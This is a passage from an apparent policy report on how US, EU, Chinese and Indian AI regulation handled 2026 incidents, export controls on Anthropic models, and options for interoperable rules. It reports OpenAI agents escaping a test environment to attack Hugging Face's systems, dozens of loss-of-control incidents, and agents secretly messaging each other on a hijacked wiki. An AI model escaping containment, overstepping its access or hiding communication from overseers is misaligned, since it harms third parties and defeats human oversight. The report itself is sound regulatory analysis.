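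| European Commission | OpenAI told it before announcing its role on 21 July | Requests for information in October | Assessing the replies; may open formal investigations in December or January |

#### Federal authorities

The victim was probably the first to tell a federal agency about the attack. The White House said on 23 July that its technology adviser, Kratsios, was monitoring the situation (Reuters, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). The FBI declined to comment on the case for Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026).

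In early August the White House showed AI companies the final version of its voluntary framework for testing new models. It contained no process for reporting incidents publicly, and officials did not let the companies photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026).

Prosecutors would struggle to apply existing law. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, but OpenAI's staff apparently didn't intend the attack. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) found lawmakers and experts divided over whether to use that statute, consumer protection rules or a new law.

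#### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than S.B. 53. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

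The state is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation it proves. If the court counted 80 violations by each, the total would be only $400,000, although the court could count many more if it treated every misled customer separately. The court orders Bonta wants, including one to give up profits from the alleged practices, could matter more to OpenAI than the fines. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the company replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's disclosure supports OpenAI on that point, but a common problem can still result from negligence.

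S.B. 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack, which injured nobody. The only kind of reportable incident that might fit is a model deceiving its developer. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that such deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. All of this would be hard to confirm before an investigation, but the purpose of a report is to let officials decide whether to investigate.

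#### The Commission and the research exemption

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to officials quoted by Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If OpenAI's staff first found the evidence on 18 July, the Commission had at most three days' notice before publication. In October the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews. The Commission wanted more detail on the attacks and whether they had affected organisations in the EU, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

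The companies' best defence may be the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI says the research model was an internal prototype that it never meant to release. The duties to reduce systemic risk and report serious incidents generally apply to models on the market. On a literal reading, a company could therefore have no duties under the Act for its most dangerous model as long as it did not release it.

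At least three arguments can be made against this defence. First, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside Hugging Face's computers was no longer in a laboratory, even if OpenAI hadn't planned that. Second, the Commission told MLex (2026) that it would decide case by case whether a company's internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market. Third, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public in July, so it had duties to assess that model's risks, although it could argue that the version in the test differed from the one it sold.

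The argument about GPT-5.6 Sol looks the safest for the Commission because it doesn't broaden the meaning of "market". Treating internal use as market placement would give the AI Office far more power over developers, but developers would be unsure which experiments count. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who helped negotiate the Act, said that deciding case by case "is not enough for legal certainty" and that legislators should update the law if the exemption proves too broad.

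*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that researchers who publish models alongside their papers on sites such as Hugging Face may lose the exemption. A university group that shares a harmless model could therefore have duties under the Act that do not apply to a company with a much more capable secret model.

#### Did the regulators share what they knew?

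There is no public sign that California, the federal government and the Commission exchanged evidence about the case. The Commission was asking OpenAI for more information in October, within weeks of California's subpoena. If it has not seen what California obtained, it may not know about the incidents missing from OpenAI's public count. California may also not know what OpenAI told the Commission in July.

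Divergence did not cause the attack. Nothing suggests that OpenAI chose where to run the test to avoid a rule, and a global standard copied from any of the existing laws would have had much the same gap. Having several regulators helped in one respect, because California could sue under general law while the Commission was working out whether the AI Act applied. But the companies can give each regulator a different part of the story, and each has to spend time collecting the same facts.

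### Gaps between the regulators

#### Models that companies use internally

Most rules on frontier models take full effect when a developer releases a model. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, which will often be more capable than any model on sale and have fewer safeguards. California and New York rely on the developer's own summaries of the risks, and the SAFE AI Act's tests of internal models are still only proposed.

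Reporting duties are also of little use if the developer doesn't notice the problem. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and exchanged messages there in about 18,000 posts over two months. Outside researchers discovered it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident on 5 September and has also filed a report with the Commission, which would not say when OpenAI sent it. The agents did no measurable damage, so it is unclear which of the EU's reporting deadlines applied, if any.

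A badly designed reporting duty can discourage companies from looking for dangers. A developer that has to report only the dangers its own risk assessment finds can avoid reporting by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum standards for assessments and regular reports on internal models, whether or not the developer plans to release them.

#### Open-weight models

For open-weight models, the country with the weakest rules on publication can determine the risk for everyone, because anyone can download the published parameters and run the model on their own computers. A government can stop a company from selling access to a closed model, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, doubts that the AI Office could remove any model from the European market. The Act does let the Commission request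 a withdrawal, but Scannell is right that this would achieve little while the model remained available online.

The attack on Hugging Face also showed how a ban on Chinese open-weight models could harm defenders. The company contained the intrusion with one such model, GLM 5.2, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban at the time. It would have deprived American defenders of a useful tool, while attackers in other countries could have kept using it. Testing models before publication is a better intervention, but a single country can require it only of developers within its reach.

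#### Incident reports that nobody can combine

Eighty escapes from test environments suggest a flaw in how developers test models, but regulators can see that pattern only if someone combines the reports, because a single escape may look like one company's mistake. Some American state laws restrict what agencies may share from companies' assessments of internal use. Arnold and Llerena find these restrictions hard to justify because the federal government has most of the expertise on national security.

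The federal government has itself become more secretive. In June the White House, citing national security, told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, according to *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026). A Senate letter objected that open findings benefit researchers (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Secrecy is reasonable for details that would help an attacker, but harder to defend for the number of incidents or the kinds of safeguard that failed.

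The AI Act already provides a way to share some of this information across the Atlantic. Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. With such an agreement, the AI Office could tell American officials about a dangerous failure without publishing it. The United States would have to decide which agency should receive the reports. CAISI is the obvious candidate, but it lost its director in July after only three months in the job.

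## Can one power make others follow its rules?

No government can dictate AI rules to the rest of the world. The EU has come closest, because companies that want European customers must obey its law, but the governments that borrowed from the AI Act mostly wrote weaker versions. American pressure has removed some digital taxes but has not persuaded the EU to drop the AI Act's duties for American developers. In June 2026, an American order led Anthropic to switch off two leading models worldwide. China offers models and training that other countries can accept without copying its laws.

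### Why agreement is hard even when everyone would gain

Agreeing on common rules is what game theorists call a coordination game with conflicting interests. Two governments may each want the other to adopt their form for reporting AI incidents, for example, but once they share a form, neither has a reason to abandon it. In a race to the bottom, by contrast, each government gains by breaking an agreement.

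Suppose the United States and the EU can each use American or European rules. If both use the same rules, the side that wrote them gets 10 points a year. The other side gets 6 because it has to change its laws and retrain its officials. If each keeps its own rules, each side gets 4 because companies do much of the compliance work twice.

| | The US uses American rules | The US uses European rules |
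|---|---|---|
| The EU uses European rules | EU 4, US 4 | EU 10, US 6 |
| The EU uses American rules | EU 6, US 10 | EU 2, US 2 |

Both sides prefer either set of shared rules to separate ones, but each may hold out, hoping the other gives in. Over ten years, the EU gets 60 points if it accepts American rules at once. If it holds out for three years and then wins, it gets (3 × 4) + (7 × 10) = 82 points. The EU does better by holding out if the Americans give in within about six and a half years. The Americans can make the same calculation, so both may be stuck with 4 points a year for a long time.

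Bargaining power depends on how well each side does without a deal. If separate rules gave the United States 5 points a year and the EU 2, the United States could gain by holding out for up to eight years, and the EU for up to five. If both know this, the EU can't win by waiting and does best to accept American rules immediately. The political scientist Stephen Krasner made a similar argument in 1991 about international communications, where states agreed on the need to coordinate and the more powerful ones largely decided how.

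A government can therefore strengthen its position by making disagreement worse for the other side, for instance with a tariff, or less harmful to itself, by developing its own chips and models. If the United States got 7 points under separate rules, it would not accept European rules that gave it 6. Kratsios's rejection of global governance in New Delhi suggests that the Trump administration believes the United States is better off with separate rules.

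### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules abroad. The effect is *de facto* when companies apply EU rules to customers elsewhere, and *de jure* when other governments copy them. An American developer that follows the AI Act only for its German customers is an example of neither, because the law requires it to do so.

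Bradford named five conditions for the effect, which AI meets only in part.

| Condition | Does it hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| A market too large to give up | Mostly. Developers have delayed products in Europe, but the leading ones still sell there |
| The capacity to write and enforce detailed rules | Partly. The AI Office can impose large fines but is short of specialists |
| The political will to regulate strictly | Less than in 2024, since the EU has postponed its high-risk rules |
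| Targets that can't escape by moving | Yes for products sold in Europe; mostly no for research and internal use |
| Products that are expensive to split into versions | Yes for the training of a model; often no for features and labels |

The last condition determines whether a company that follows EU rules in Europe will also follow them elsewhere. If EU law affects which data a developer can use for training, a second model for other markets could cost as much as the first. But a company can tell users in Europe that they are talking to a machine and leave out the notice in India at almost no cost. Apple goes further and separates its products by device within Europe, offering Siri AI on Macs but not on iPhones.

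In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) adapted Bradford's fourth condition to include customers. If compliance makes a product worse or more expensive and customers stop buying it, the company has more reason to leave Europe or to sell a non-compliant version elsewhere. They expected demand for some AI products to be steady enough to prevent this.

The EU relies on its market partly because it has few other ways to influence AI. In *The EU's Response to the Fragmented Emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, Briganti Dini (2025) writes that the EU depends almost entirely on American and Chinese technology, which leaves it with its market and its influence over international norms. He also doubts that fines worry the largest companies, since even penalties of billions of euros have had little effect on them. The AI Act's power to restrict a model's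 access to the market is a more serious threat, but using it would also deprive European customers of the model.

### The predictions of 2022

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote two years before the AI Act became law, when the Commission's proposal had no specific duties for general-purpose models. They expected parts of the law to produce both kinds of Brussels effect, and some of their predictions have held up better than others.

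| Prediction in 2022 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies will sell some EU-compliant high-risk products worldwide, such as medical devices and worker management systems | Untested, because the EU postponed these rules |
| Developers of general-purpose models may build in EU requirements | Partly right; most leading American developers signed at least part of the Code of Practice |
| Other governments will copy parts of the law, especially those that trade heavily with the EU | Partly right; South Korea and Vietnam passed laws based on risk, but Japan chose a much lighter one |
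| China is more likely than the United States to copy the EU | Doubtful; China writes separate rules for different uses, and Colorado passed an EU-style law before replacing it |
| A "Washington effect" is unlikely, because the United States won't pass stricter laws than the EU | Right about federal legislation, but the US government restricted two models worldwide without a new law |

#### Companies

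A survey of corporate disclosures by UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation offers some evidence of a *de facto* effect. Of the companies that cite the AI Act, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU, according to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. But Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report* notes that only 13% of the nearly 3,000 companies claim to follow any formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cite the Act. These figures imply that about 96 companies based outside the EU cite it, or 3% of the sample, and roughly 34 of them are American.

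Hajdari wrongly assumes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act. Many of them probably sell in Europe and are therefore bound by it. Citing a law also doesn't show that a company follows it outside Europe. The survey would be better evidence if it showed, for example, that an American bank with no European customers had adopted the Act's rules on human oversight.

The case for a *de facto* effect is stronger for frontier models. A developer that tests a model for the AI Office will usually sell the same model outside the EU, so customers there benefit if it fixes any flaws. But developers had promised safety frameworks in Seoul more than a year before the EU published its code. The code made that promise more detailed and gave a regulator a way to check whether developers kept it.

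#### Governments

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's AI Act in several respects. It imposes special duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as hiring and health care, and requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But its maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), less than a thousandth of the EU's, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Its safety duties for the most capable models start at 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as California's. That threshold comes from President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, and it continued to influence other laws after Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

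Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025 that sorts systems by risk and requires conformity assessment for high-risk ones. Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill a year earlier, with a list of banned uses and fines of up to 2% of turnover, but the lower house had not passed it by the end of 2025. Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025, by contrast, lets the government investigate harm and advise companies but contains no fines.

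These countries adopted the EU's categories more readily than its penalties. This fits one of the mechanisms Siegmann and Anderljung describe, in which governments use an EU law as a ready-made draft and keep what suits their own goals. It is less clear how much they would have done without the EU, since the OECD had already spread many of the same ideas. Colorado's reversal also shows that a government can drop the European model as easily as it adopted it.

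### Tariffs and trade talks

Unlike the EU, the United States wants other governments to have fewer digital rules, at least for American companies. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations. That August he also threatened to restrict exports of American chips.

These threats have worked best against taxes. Canada cancelled its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it and a day before the first payments were due. India abolished its 6% levy on online advertising from April 2025, as it prepared for trade talks with Washington. A government can give up a small tax without much protest at home, and the gain from avoiding a tariff is easy to see. In November 2025 South Korea also promised that its rules on online platforms would not discriminate against American companies.

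The EU has conceded less. In a joint statement of August 2025, it agreed with the United States to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and confirmed that it would not introduce fees for heavy users of telecoms networks. It also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and to align its security requirements for such technology with American ones. But the Commission insisted that its digital laws were not up for negotiation. It fined the platform X €120 million in December 2025. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed those laws, from entering the United States. The fine on Google in July 2026 and the start of AI Act enforcement in August suggest that such pressure hasn't stopped the Commission from enforcing its rules.

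Trump's threats also became harder to carry out. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law he had used for many of his tariffs doesn't authorise tariffs. Other trade laws do, but they require an investigation first or limit a tariff's size and duration. In the coordination game, the EU has less to fear from disagreement if a tariff will take months to impose and a court may overturn it.

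The administration has also tried to make American technology more attractive. An executive order of July 2025 created a programme to export, with government help on financing, complete packages of American AI, including chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. A country that builds its hospitals' software on such a package will probably find American technical standards easiest to use. It will also depend on continued permission from the American government, as the customers of one American company discovered in June 2026.

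### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, to find and fix flaws in their software.

Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export either model or give access to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The order didn't affect its other models.

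The government acted after researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, reported a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the weakness narrow and said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later tested eight other models, some of them much less capable, and found that all could produce the most worrying result in Amazon's report, code that exploited a software flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but if it is right, suspending access to Fable did not remove the danger.

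On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. It lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported that Washington had kept its restrictions on Mythos, but Digital Policy Alert records the end of the controls on both models. The difference hardly mattered to an Indian agency, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over which foreign partners could have Mythos, so Washington kept much of its influence over access after the formal order had ended.

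Anthropic also promised American officials expanded early access to its most capable models, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for government tests. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests from programmers. The filter applies to users everywhere, so programmers in Munich and Mumbai now work with a safeguard that American officials helped to shape. This is the clearest example so far of a Washington effect in AI. DW reported that OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

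The legal basis for the order was weak. One of the provisions the department cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, yet the order covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown notes that under official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, remote use of software was not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a customer who sends a question and receives an answer never sees the model's code or parameters. The government could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers.

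An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never decide the main question. Other companies still can't be sure whether Washington is allowed to do the same to them, and that uncertainty gives officials influence.

### Europe after the order

Being an ally gave European governments little protection. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos for the EU's cybersecurity agency, but now the Commission had to negotiate with the White House about an American company's product.

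The European Commission's public response to the US export controls on Anthropic was restrained. Spokesman Thomas Regnier said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described Europe as an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*). French leaders called for faster support for Mistral.

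Austria urged the EU to consider hosting Anthropic, according to The News International's *Austria lobbies EU to host Anthropic; Seeking AI sovereignty* (2026). Moving some computers to Vienna would probably not have freed Anthropic from the US order, which applied to exports by an American company and to foreigners wherever they were. To escape it, Anthropic would have had to move its ownership, staff and model beyond the reach of American law, and the US government could have treated the transfer of the model itself as an export.

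Trust between the United States and the EU had been falling before the order, for reasons unrelated to AI. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, describes Trump's failed attempt in early 2026 to annex Greenland, an autonomous territory of Denmark, as a turning point for European officials. It made them more determined to rely less on American technology. As a result, Scott argues, the two sides struggle to cooperate even where their policies are similar, such as on app store competition or children's safety online. Officials who agree with Washington in private may find it politically risky to say so.

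In June 2026 the Commission proposed its European Technological Sovereignty Package, with plans for advanced chips, AI infrastructure and open-source software. Commission President von der Leyen said "we cannot afford to depend on others" for the technology behind hospitals and energy grids. She has promoted digital sovereignty throughout her second term, since before the dispute over Greenland and the order on Anthropic.

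The package can't quickly make Europe independent. France wants to replace American suppliers, while Poland and other eastern members are reluctant to weaken ties with the United States, which helps defend them. European governments can't match the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies plan to spend on infrastructure, and large EU-funded projects have run late. Open-source software would be harder for the US government to switch off, but much of it comes from outside Europe. According to Scott, one European government tried an open-source model from a non-EU company and found significant biases it hadn't expected.

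The EU's plans to buy American chips also conflict with its talk of sovereignty. The chips would give researchers in Europe more computing power, and the United States would find it harder to take them back than to cut off access to a model. But the EU would still need American permission to buy the next generation, so its new spending plans have done little so far to reduce its dependence.

### China's offer to developing countries

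China regulates AI through separate rules for particular uses, such as recommendation algorithms, chatbots and deepfakes. Developers of public chatbots that could influence opinion must register their algorithms and pass a security assessment. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry a visible and a hidden label. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes this as a policy of "small steps", which lets officials adapt quickly but may leave gaps when a new kind of product appears.

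Few democracies would copy the Chinese rules on political content, and China doesn't require them to. It mainly offers practical help. Through the Digital Silk Road, a programme of digital investment and cooperation, it helps developing countries with networks and technical projects. It also leads a group at the United Nations on building AI skills. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai, and presented it as a way to prevent AI from becoming exclusive to a few countries and companies.

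The proposal's offer to share technology appeals to governments that Washington and Brussels rarely consult. A country that can't afford to train its own model may care more about getting engineers and cheap computing than about how an audit rule is worded. But the proposal covers technology sharing in more detail than developers' duties, so it wouldn't necessarily bring national rules closer together. Basing the body in Shanghai would also give China considerable influence over its agenda.

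Chinese open-weight models may matter more than the new organisation. Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to have little *de facto* influence on foreign products, except through exports by Chinese companies. Since then, developers such as Alibaba have published capable models. A ministry in Nairobi that has downloaded one can keep using it without a foreign government's permission, but it also inherits the choices the Chinese developer made in training, which can include political ones.

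The American order therefore helped China's case. A government that wants other countries to adopt its technology has to convince them that it won't cut them off, and downloaded models make that easier to believe. Buyers can keep the models they have downloaded, though they still depend on others for updates and for the chips that run the models.

### India bargains with both sides

India had even more reason than Europe to worry about access. Indian industry estimates ranked the country second among Anthropic's markets by use, and in early June India had reportedly joined the small group with access to an earlier version of Mythos, as The Wire noted. On 25 June Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, told reporters in Washington that India needed assurances against sudden cut-offs before it could build such models into its public systems, according to the ANI news agency report *India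 Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026).

India received a promise that it could not enforce. *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) reported that, according to New Delhi, Washington had pledged continued access. But days later an American official, Jacob Helberg, described a gradual release to trusted partners, according to *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India "should not settle for discretionary access" and should ask for the same treatment as American allies, or at least for published criteria.

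India had already learned a similar lesson over access to chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Close allies were exempt, but India was not. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. In February 2026 India and the United States published a framework for a trade deal that included more trade in the graphics processing units India needs for its subsidised computing pool. They also agreed to address "burdensome" barriers to digital trade. That month India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals for AI.

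India also concluded negotiations on a free trade agreement with the EU in January 2026, a week before Trump announced the American deal. Having two large partners makes it easier for India to refuse either one. The European agreement lowers tariffs on goods, but it doesn't exempt the Bengaluru hiring company from a conformity assessment. If Indian firms export enough software to Europe, India may eventually find it convenient to write compatible rules. Siegmann and Anderljung expected trade to spread EU law in this way.

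India can also offer foreign companies the data centres they need. Its February 2026 budget proposed a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that use Indian data centres to sell cloud services worldwide. More data centres in India would bring investment and jobs, and perhaps some bargaining power. But they wouldn't have protected India from the June order, which depended on the user's nationality, not the computer's location.

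In India, the order strengthened calls for self-reliance. The government began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control, according to Kumar in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes proposals for a fund of ₹500 billion (about $5 billion) a year and for wider use of open-source and Chinese models. Meanwhile, the IT ministry tested critical software with other models, which Krishnan estimated to be 60–70% as capable as Mythos. Those models may find many common flaws, but attackers with a better model could find the ones they miss.

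### Which kinds of leverage have changed rules?

| Leverage | What it changed | What it has not changed |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the EU market | Developers' documents and tests; parts of the laws in South Korea and Vietnam | Federal law in the United States; India's rules so far |
| American tariffs and trade talks | Canada's digital tax and probably India's levy | The AI Act's duties for American developers |
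| American control over models | Who could use Fable and Mythos; Anthropic's safeguards and its promises to the US government | European and Indian AI law |
| Chinese models and training | Which models some companies consider using | Little sign of changes to other countries' AI laws |
| European and Indian self-reliance | Spending plans and India's methods of testing software | Dependence on American frontier models |

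Access to the EU market has had the most effect on AI rules themselves. Its influence is slow and is strongest on companies, which can compare the cost of compliance with the value of European sales. Governments copy only the parts of the EU's rules they find useful. The delay to the high-risk rules weakens this influence, because other countries can't yet see whether those rules work and companies have less reason to redesign their products.

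American control over models is much faster, but so far it has changed access to models, not foreign law. India's decision to write an AI law doesn't appear to result from the order, because Vaishnaw had announced the need for one on 11 June, the day before Anthropic received the letter. The EU began enforcing the AI Act on schedule in August. The US government didn't ask India or the EU to change a rule in return for access, so the episode doesn't show how they would respond if it did. A threat to withdraw a model used to run hospitals or banks would be much harder to resist than a tariff on cars.

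Using this power also reduces it, because customers start looking for alternatives. Indian companies are considering open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen, partly because they are cheaper to run. Gupta reports that companies that switch may not come back soon even if Washington relaxes its policy, because they would have to test their systems, retrain and obtain regulatory certification again.

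## How can different national rules be made to work together?

Governments can keep different AI laws and still let the same test or document satisfy several of them. This is called interoperability, and it is less demanding than harmonisation, which means making the laws the same. The United States, the EU and India already share some terms and voluntary standards. But none of the three accepts another's tests or approvals of AI systems, and the one AI treaty that both the United States and the EU have signed had not taken effect by late October 2026.

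| Option, from least to most demanding | What a government must accept | United States | EU | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Common terms and questions | Takes part | Takes part | Partly, through the G20; not in the G7 |
| Technical standards | Procedures written with foreign experts | Voluntary | Writing its own for the AI Act | Voluntary |
| Joint testing | Shared methods and results | Founding member of the network | Founding member | Not a founding member |
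| Mutual recognition | Another government's tests or approvals | None for AI | None for AI, but the AI Act allows for it | None for AI |
| Treaty | Binding duties | Signed, not ratified | Ratified | Not signed |

### Shared vocabulary

The G7 group of rich democracies began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, under Japan's presidency. Its voluntary code of conduct lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, such as testing models before release and reporting incidents. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a questionnaire in which developers explain how they follow the code, and it publishes their answers. The topics of the questionnaire's seven sections include how a company finds risks, protects its models and handles incidents.

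Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. If a government used the same questions in its own law, these companies would need only one set of answers. But nobody verifies the answers. A company that tests a model's hacking skills for an afternoon and one that tests them for three months can both truthfully report that they test. Similarly, Fritz and Giardini found that governments carry out shared principles in different ways.

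Common terms would be most useful for incident reports, because regulators can't count similar failures if each defines them differently. At a meeting hosted by Finland and Norway on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot in which governments, businesses and other users of AI would report failures and near misses. Participants would first agree on categories and which details to record, then look for a secure way to exchange reports. Wong pointed out that most information about the safety of frontier models now comes from their developers (EconoTimes, *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*, 2026). Reports from users would have helped in the case of Hugging Face, which noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. The hosts promised further talks between experts but gave no timetable and did not say that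 the pilot would go ahead.

### Technical standards

A technical standard sets out a procedure, and an outside auditor can check whether a company follows it. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in December 2023, describes a system for managing AI. To earn a certificate, a company must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself and correct what it finds. An accredited auditor examines the evidence and returns for regular checks. The Bengaluru company that sells hiring software could show one certificate to customers in Stuttgart, Denver and Mumbai. India's standards body has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, but no Indian law requires companies to follow it.

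An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's procedures and doesn't show that any particular product is fair or safe. It also doesn't satisfy the AI Act, because the standard lets an organisation weigh risks in light of its own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. European standards bodies are therefore writing a separate standard for quality management and others on subjects such as accuracy and data. The Commission asked for these standards in 2023, but the standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline. Until they finish, a foreign company that wants to sell in Europe has to guess what the European standards will add to the international one.

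World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. The EU has a good case for the exception, because a standard about how a company is run doesn't specify how accurate a medical device must be. But every requirement the EU adds makes the shared certificate less useful.

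NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, helps companies compare frameworks without changing any of them. It publishes "crosswalks", tables that match its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework with other documents, including ISO/IEC 42001 and guidance from Japan and Singapore. For example, NIST's framework includes evaluating bias and documenting the results. A crosswalk shows where another framework includes the same step, so a company can use the same test results for both.

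A crosswalk has no legal force, and two items with similar headings can require different amounts of work. Political decisions can also make the frameworks diverge. America's AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework, while the EU still expects providers to look for discrimination. A company that tested only what a revised American framework mentions might then have too little evidence for the EU.

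### Joint testing

Ten members, including the United States, the European Commission, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, founded an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. It has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes did.

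The network's first joint test, on one of Meta's Llama models, showed that small differences in test setup can change the score. The second covered two models in ten languages. Safeguards worked slightly less well in languages other than English, and people had to check the automatic grading. One of the languages was Telugu, which tens of millions of Indians speak, although India was not a founding member of the network. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, including whether they would leak sensitive data or assist with fraud and cyberattacks.

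These exercises improved testing methods but did not determine whether a company could release a model. The American and British institutes came closer to that in late 2024, when they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published their findings. But the companies had volunteered for the tests, and they made the final decision about whether to release the models.

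Joint tests are most useful as preparation for mutual recognition, because a regulator is unlikely to rely on a foreign test that its own staff can't reproduce. The White House stopped CAISI from publishing its evaluations, so other governments can't check them, although CAISI can still share results privately with allies.

### What aviation and the 1998 agreement show about mutual recognition

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 for six groups of products. Each side kept its own rules for most of these products, but an American laboratory could test a radio against European rules and issue a certificate that European authorities would accept, and a European laboratory could do the same for the American market.

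| Sector | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment and electromagnetic interference | Worked | Laboratories could measure results precisely, and both sides already relied on outside laboratories |
| Electrical safety | Stalled | The US workplace safety agency insisted on approving laboratories itself |
| Medicines (factory inspections) | Stalled, then worked from 2017 | Regulators spent years observing each other's inspectors |

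The US Food and Drug Administration did not finish assessing the medicines inspectorates of all EU member states until July 2019, 21 years after the agreement. It had to judge each national authority separately, because factory inspections could be stricter in one member state than in another. AI regulators would face the same difficulty with high-risk systems, which 27 countries supervise, but would find general-purpose models easier because they have a single European supervisor.

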